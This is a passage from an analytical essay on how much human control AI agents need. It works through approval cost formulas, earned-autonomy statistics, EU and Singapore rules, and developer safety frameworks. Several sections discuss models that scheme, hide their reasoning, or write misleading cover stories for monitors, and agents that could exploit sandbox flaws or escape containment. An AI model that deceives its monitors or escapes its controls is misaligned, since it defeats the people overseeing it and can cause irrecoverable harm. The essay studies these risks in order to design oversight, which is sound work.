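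The engineer can also learn a lot by checking once before going to bed. In the earlier example, 40% of jobs have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 45 hours. After running for an hour, the agent has done about five hours' worth of work. By then, there is a 97% chance that something has gone wrong if the job is one of the hard ones, compared with 7% if it is an easier one. If a careful check finds no error, the chance that the job is hard falls from 40% to about 2%.

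That would be a good reason to let the agent continue, but not to skip the morning review. Without tests to catch its errors, the agent would still have roughly a 40% chance of going wrong during the other 35 hours' worth of work.

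## How control should rise with stakes and capability

An engineer who lets an agent run overnight has to decide which of its actions are worth a phone call at 3 a.m. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that the person reviewing it would stop it if it were, *L* the loss if it went ahead, and *c* the cost of the review. Asking for approval pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

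The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a review costs $2, or one minute of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. If the engineer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the people in Anthropic's test did, a review is worth its cost only for actions that could cause a loss of more than about $14,700. If the engineer catches 90%, that threshold falls to about $2,200.

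| Share of actions that are harmful | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 13.6% | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $147,000 | $22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,700 | $2,200 |
| 1 in 50 | $735 | $111 |

An overseer may gain more by choosing carefully which actions to have reviewed than by finding a better reviewer. If one in 50 of the actions selected is harmful, even an inattentive reviewer is worth paying $2 to check an action that could lose more than $735.

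The loss *L* should exclude any damage that someone could repair later. Restoring a deleted branch might take $50 of an engineer's time, so having the inattentive reviewer approve each deletion would cost $2 and prevent less than a cent of loss on average. The cost *c* should include the time the agent spends waiting. If a call at 3 a.m. costs $200 in lost sleep and delayed work, waking even a reviewer who catches 90% is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about $222,000.

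Human approval is worth less when an automated check already stops most harmful actions. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers raised the share of harmful actions caught by only about 0.6 percentage points. At that rate, a $2 review is worth its cost only if a harmful action would cause more than about $350,000 in losses. Reviewers could add much more on ambiguous requests, which the test didn't include.

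### Losses that nobody can recover

The calculation works for losses that average out over many cases, but not for losses such as a company's bankruptcy or a patient's death. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds will lose money on some of them and can treat those losses as a cost of doing business.

Suppose an action earns a company $5,000 each time but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the company, which is worth $20 million. The average loss is $2,000 per action, so each action seems to make a profit of $3,000. But the chance that the company has been destroyed is nearly 10% after 1,000 actions and 63% after 10,000, and a destroyed company can't earn later profits to make up for the loss.

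The formula also shows only whether a review is worth its price, and a review can be worth its price even when the action is far too dangerous to take. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 million, a $2 review that catches 13.6% of such errors prevents an average loss of $13,600. The review is well worth $2, but an average loss of $86,400 remains.

Limiting the total chance of an irrecoverable loss is more practical than treating *L* as infinite, which would rule out anything with the slightest chance of killing someone, including driving to work. The limit determines how much risk each action can carry. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a loss per year, and its agent takes 5,000 actions a year that could cause one. Each action can then carry a risk of at most 1 in 5 million. If 1 in 1,000 of these actions would be disastrous without review, a reviewer who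 catches 90% of the disastrous ones reduces the risk per action to 1 in 10,000, which is still 500 times too high.

No realistic reviewer could close that gap, so the company has to change what the agent can do. The simplest way is to prohibit some actions. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests but doesn't let it handle those involving live deployments, security changes or permissions, which make up about a tenth of the total. The example comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

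Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the size of a loss without banning the whole activity. If an agent's account limits each payment to $500, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad payments prevents an average loss of 45 cents per payment, so a $2 approval costs more than it saves. The account also needs a daily limit, or the agent could make many small payments. IMDA recommends building such limits into the system instead of relying on instructions to the agent, especially for higher-risk actions.

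A company can require two people to agree on decisions that are too important to leave to one person but too useful to ban. But two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of harmful actions will together catch only about 25% if they work independently, and fewer if the second assumes the first was careful. A two-person rule therefore suits a few decisions a week, made by people with time to investigate, and would add little to a stream of routine prompts.

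The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind. The current text of *Article 14*, the Act's section on human oversight, prohibits organizations from acting on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover police, migration, border or asylum work where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. That is a large exception, since a mistaken match can do some of its worst harm in those settings.

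### What changes when the model improves

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so *p* falls. But people therefore give it more power, so *L* rises. Its work also takes longer to understand, which raises *c* and lowers *d*. The table uses invented figures to show how these changes can combine.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
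| Possible loss | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of a review | $2 | $6 |
| Average loss prevented per review | $10 | $10 |
| Average loss that gets through | $10 | $30 |

How much control a better model needs depends a lot on what people let it do. The newer model in this example is ten times as reliable, yet the average loss per action triples. A review is still worth its cost, but it costs three times as much as before and prevents no more harm. The newer model could easily be safer with other figures, for example if the company kept its permissions the same.

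So far *p* has combined accidents with deliberate harm. Practice and training should reduce accidents, but not necessarily the chance that a model is scheming, and a more skilful schemer would be harder to catch.

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that an action is part of a deliberate attempt to cause a $1 billion loss, and a reviewer would catch 1% of such attempts. The average loss is $1,000 per action. One reviewer prevents $10 of that, and a second prevents roughly another $10. Limiting the agent's permissions so that it can lose at most $1 million cuts the average loss to $1. Against deception, adding a different kind of control, such as a permission limit, therefore reduces losses far more than adding another reviewer.

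There is some evidence that deception is already becoming harder to detect. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" to satisfy monitors. Her sources are anonymous and she doesn't say how often this happens, so the report supports a lower value of *d* but doesn't show how much lower.

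Permissions limit the loss only if the model can't get around them. OpenAI says its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The isolated workspace may contain a flaw that such an agent could use. An engineer then can't work out the worst possible loss from a list of credentials alone, and testers have to attack the workspace as a hostile model would.

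Long runs are another reason to change the kind of control. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to do better. It also built a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who lets the agent continue if the alarm is false. This saves the user's attention for moments when harm is more likely, but the user doesn't see anything the monitor misses. If one alert in ten is real, a $2 review is worth its cost when the harm at stake exceeds about $147, even if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of real problems.

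### Earning autonomy

Many people want to relax control over an agent as it builds up a record of reliable work, just as a new employee may need a signature for every purchase at first and for hardly any a year later. Zhu and Cai propose a version of this called "justified delegation", in which an agent's range of actions grows only where there is evidence that its authority has limits and that people can detect its failures and recover from them. They offer it as a rule of thumb and don't set a score that an agent has to reach.

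Statistics can supply part of such a score. If an agent fails at a rate *q*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *q* gives approximately

*q* = 3/*n*.

An overseer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If the agent fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the overseer needs about 47,000 trials to show the same thing.

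By the break-even formula, approval costs more than it saves once *p* falls below *c*/(*dL*). Combined with this bound, that means an agent needs 3*dL*/*c* clean trials before its overseer can stop requiring approval. The table assumes that a review costs $2 and catches 90% of harmful actions.

| Possible loss | Approval stops paying when harm is rarer than | Clean trials needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
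| $100 | 1 in 45 | 135 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 4,500 | 13,500 |
| $1 million | 1 in 450,000 | 1.35 million |

Earned autonomy is practical when the possible loss is small. An agent that sorts invoices could earn the right to work alone in a few days, but no company is likely to collect 1.35 million clean trials of an action that could cost it $1 million. The formula also requires fewer trials when the reviewer is poor, because the overseer loses little by dropping the review. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6%, about 2,000 clean trials would be enough for a $10,000 action. That is a sound reason to stop paying for the review, but it doesn't make the agent any safer.

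The trials also have to resemble the work the agent will do. An agent that takes 2,100 actions a night would complete 30,000 in about two weeks, but most of them would be harmless edits. If only 20 a night affect anything outside the workspace, collecting 30,000 of those would take 1,500 nights, or about four years. Actions within one run also aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions may repeat the same error all night. If reviewers recognize only 39% of faults, the overseer needs about 77,000 trials instead of 30,000.

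Even a long track record loses its value when the model changes. If a company needs four years to establish that a model is safe but replaces its model every six months, it will replace each one before it finishes. It can shorten the process by giving the new model old tasks and comparing the results, much as OpenAI replayed earlier internal work to test its monitor for long runs. But replayed tasks can't show how the new model would handle work that the company never trusted the old one to do.

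A change of task has a similar effect. An agent that has made 30,000 edits to a test database without error has given little evidence of how it would handle the live one, where the same kind of command could cut off customers.

The bound also depends on incentives staying the same. If a model is scheming, its clean trials show only that it hasn't yet found an opportunity worth taking. Attackers also have more reason to plant instructions for an agent once they learn that it can make payments without approval. So when an agent gains new powers, its overseer should treat its old record as weak evidence about how it will use them, and should be ready to take the powers back.

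### What the European and Singaporean rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". According to the European Commission's text, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". They must also be aware of automation bias. Except for some biometric systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a company could comply mainly through monitoring and a working stop button.

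These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in products such as medical devices. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the governments in the Council of the EU, presents the delay as a way to give companies more certainty. White & Case points out that many of the technical standards companies would need are still in development.

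Even then, the rules won't apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The category covers safety components of certain products and eight areas such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that migrates a retailer's customer database probably wouldn't, however long it ran unattended. The Act has separate duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

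The word "commensurate" also leaves a lot open, including how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods an inspector might use, from a simple checklist to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice matters because the approval prompts in Anthropic's test would have satisfied a checklist requiring that a person be able to refuse a command, yet people approved most of the dangerous commands.

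Singapore's guidance is not law, but it gives companies much more detail about agents. IMDA asks them to consider how bad an agent's failure would be (*L*), which depends on factors such as its access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They should also consider how likely a failure is (*p*), given the complexity of the task and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. IMDA wants human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, for unusual behavior, and wherever users have set limits. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the system should refuse the action.

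Dayos also asked whether a person could realistically review the action, a question that corresponds to *d* and *c*. It used the answers to sort its IT requests into three tiers. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it takes effect. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%.

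The scheme is sensible, but its lowest tier shows how easily a company can misjudge stakes. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can cancel an impostor's new password in seconds, but the impostor will still know what was in any files they read before the audit.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA also describes, takes a different approach. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval of a shell command lasts permanently for a project or command, although shell commands can do more damage than most edits. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, so the protection depends on an automated check flagging that command.

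Singapore also convened a meeting on AI safety in May 2026, which led to a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report's section on human oversight says that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also calls for monitoring, reviews of work in batches and help from other AI systems. It allows companies to relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable, but not to grant autonomy by default.

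The principle sets no required number of clean trials, and the contributors acknowledge a larger gap. Their advice covers agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, but not agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as built, for which a good record would be least reassuring.

### Rules that depend on capability

AI developers' own safety frameworks start from what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two main thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The second requirement covers harm that a model can do inside the company before it has any customers, which use-based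 rules can miss.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, the highest threshold, and did so in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this on September 1, 2026, and still released the model two days later, but under stricter conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

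Thresholds are useful because a company chooses them before it knows which product they will delay. That advantage disappears if the company rewrites them when a model gets close to them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework, which mostly dates from 2023, as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. There is a good case for updating rules written for much weaker models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision reflects better evidence or commercial pressure.

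Anthropic has had a similar argument with its critics. Its 2025 policy generally barred it from deploying a model that had passed a capability threshold until the required safeguards were in place. The 2026 version relies more on the company's judgment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as its basic design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic has since allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This makes the company's judgment easier to challenge but doesn't restore a fixed point where the company must stop.

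A company that wants to match control to risk has to consider both an agent's capability and its use, because a threshold or rule based on only one can miss risky agents. A weak agent with access to a hospital's medication records is well below any developer's capability threshold, and a very strong agent doing research inside an AI company may fall outside the high-risk uses in European law.

### Systems that might have to wait

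Some people think no available control is good enough for the strongest models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

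OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some employees still fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Mills doesn't report how many people hold each view or what the tests involved, so her article is better evidence of serious disagreement than of how dangerous the models are. But neither company's reply, as she quotes it, denies the problem.

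The argument for waiting follows from the limit on irrecoverable losses. If a model can escape the workspace that contains it, permissions no longer limit *L*. If it can deceive its reviewers, *d* may be close to zero. If it can recognize tests, nobody can estimate *p* with much confidence. A company then cannot justify saying that total risk is below any particular limit, and the only control left is not to run the model.

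The danger determines what the company should refrain from doing. Keeping a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents ran on models that OpenAI hadn't released. In August 2026, Anthropic said that it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2 but that staff used it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the worry is that a model might sabotage research or escape, heavy internal use is one of the riskiest things a company can do with it. Preventing those harms requires restricting internal use too, and perhaps training, because agents may already be acting on real computers during training.

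Waiting also has drawbacks, since a delayed model can't help its users or help researchers find better safeguards. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, though the company admits it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

Restricting one model may also do little to slow a company's research overall. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it devoted to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. That shift is harmless, or even helpful, if the other models are safer. Similarly, if one company pauses, its competitors could continue. This is a reason to prefer industry-wide limits, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised.

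The companies have promised to slow down without settling when they would do so. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it finds it can't sufficiently safeguard, and its two-week pause in July shows it can act. Anthropic said in August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In both cases the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under a firmer commitment, the company would name a test, have outsiders run it, and keep the model switched off until the model passed.

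### The least each side would accept

Supporters of the four standards would reach different conclusions about the same job, but as the stakes rise they often want to borrow one another's controls. The table gives the minimum controls that each group's arguments seem to require. Longer tasks mostly add logs, alerts and scheduled checks. Higher stakes add approval before particular actions, and greater capability adds hostile testing. The groups differ most over an overnight change to live data. Supporters of review afterwards would rely on backups and a gradual release, while supporters of prior approval would still want someone phoned for approval, even at 3 a.m.

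| Job | Prior approval | Interruptibility | Review afterwards | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on a prototype; easy to undo; model too weak to scheme | Permission for the task as a whole | A stop button | Basic tests and a look at the result | No hostile testing; limited permissions |
| Overnight rewrite in an isolated workspace; low stakes until release; capable model | An approved plan, and approval before release | Alerts, and a stop that the harness enforces | Tests during the night, a protected log and a morning review | A tested workspace, and a search for hidden backdoors before release |
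| Overnight change to a live customer database; high stakes; capable model | The same, plus approval before the live change and any departure from the plan | Someone on call, automatic pauses and a rehearsed way to halt safely | Backups, a gradual release and a review at each stage | A passed test of the whole system, with realistic catch rates for its reviewers |
| One payment large enough to ruin the company; takes a minute; any model | Two people who check the payment separately | A delay long enough for someone to cancel it | A person who releases the payment, since later review is too late | No credential that lets the agent pay alone |
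| Weeks of research by many agents inside an AI company; very high stakes; model that could be scheming | Approved plans, and approval for new access or training runs | Staff on duty who can cut off machines and credentials without the agents' cooperation | Reviews at milestones and random times, using logs the agents can't change | A current test by outsiders, repeated for each stronger model |
| Any job with irrecoverable stakes; model that has defeated its containment in tests | Don't run it, because reviewers may not understand what they approve | Don't run it, because the stop may fail | Don't run it, because review may come too late | Don't run it until new safeguards pass |
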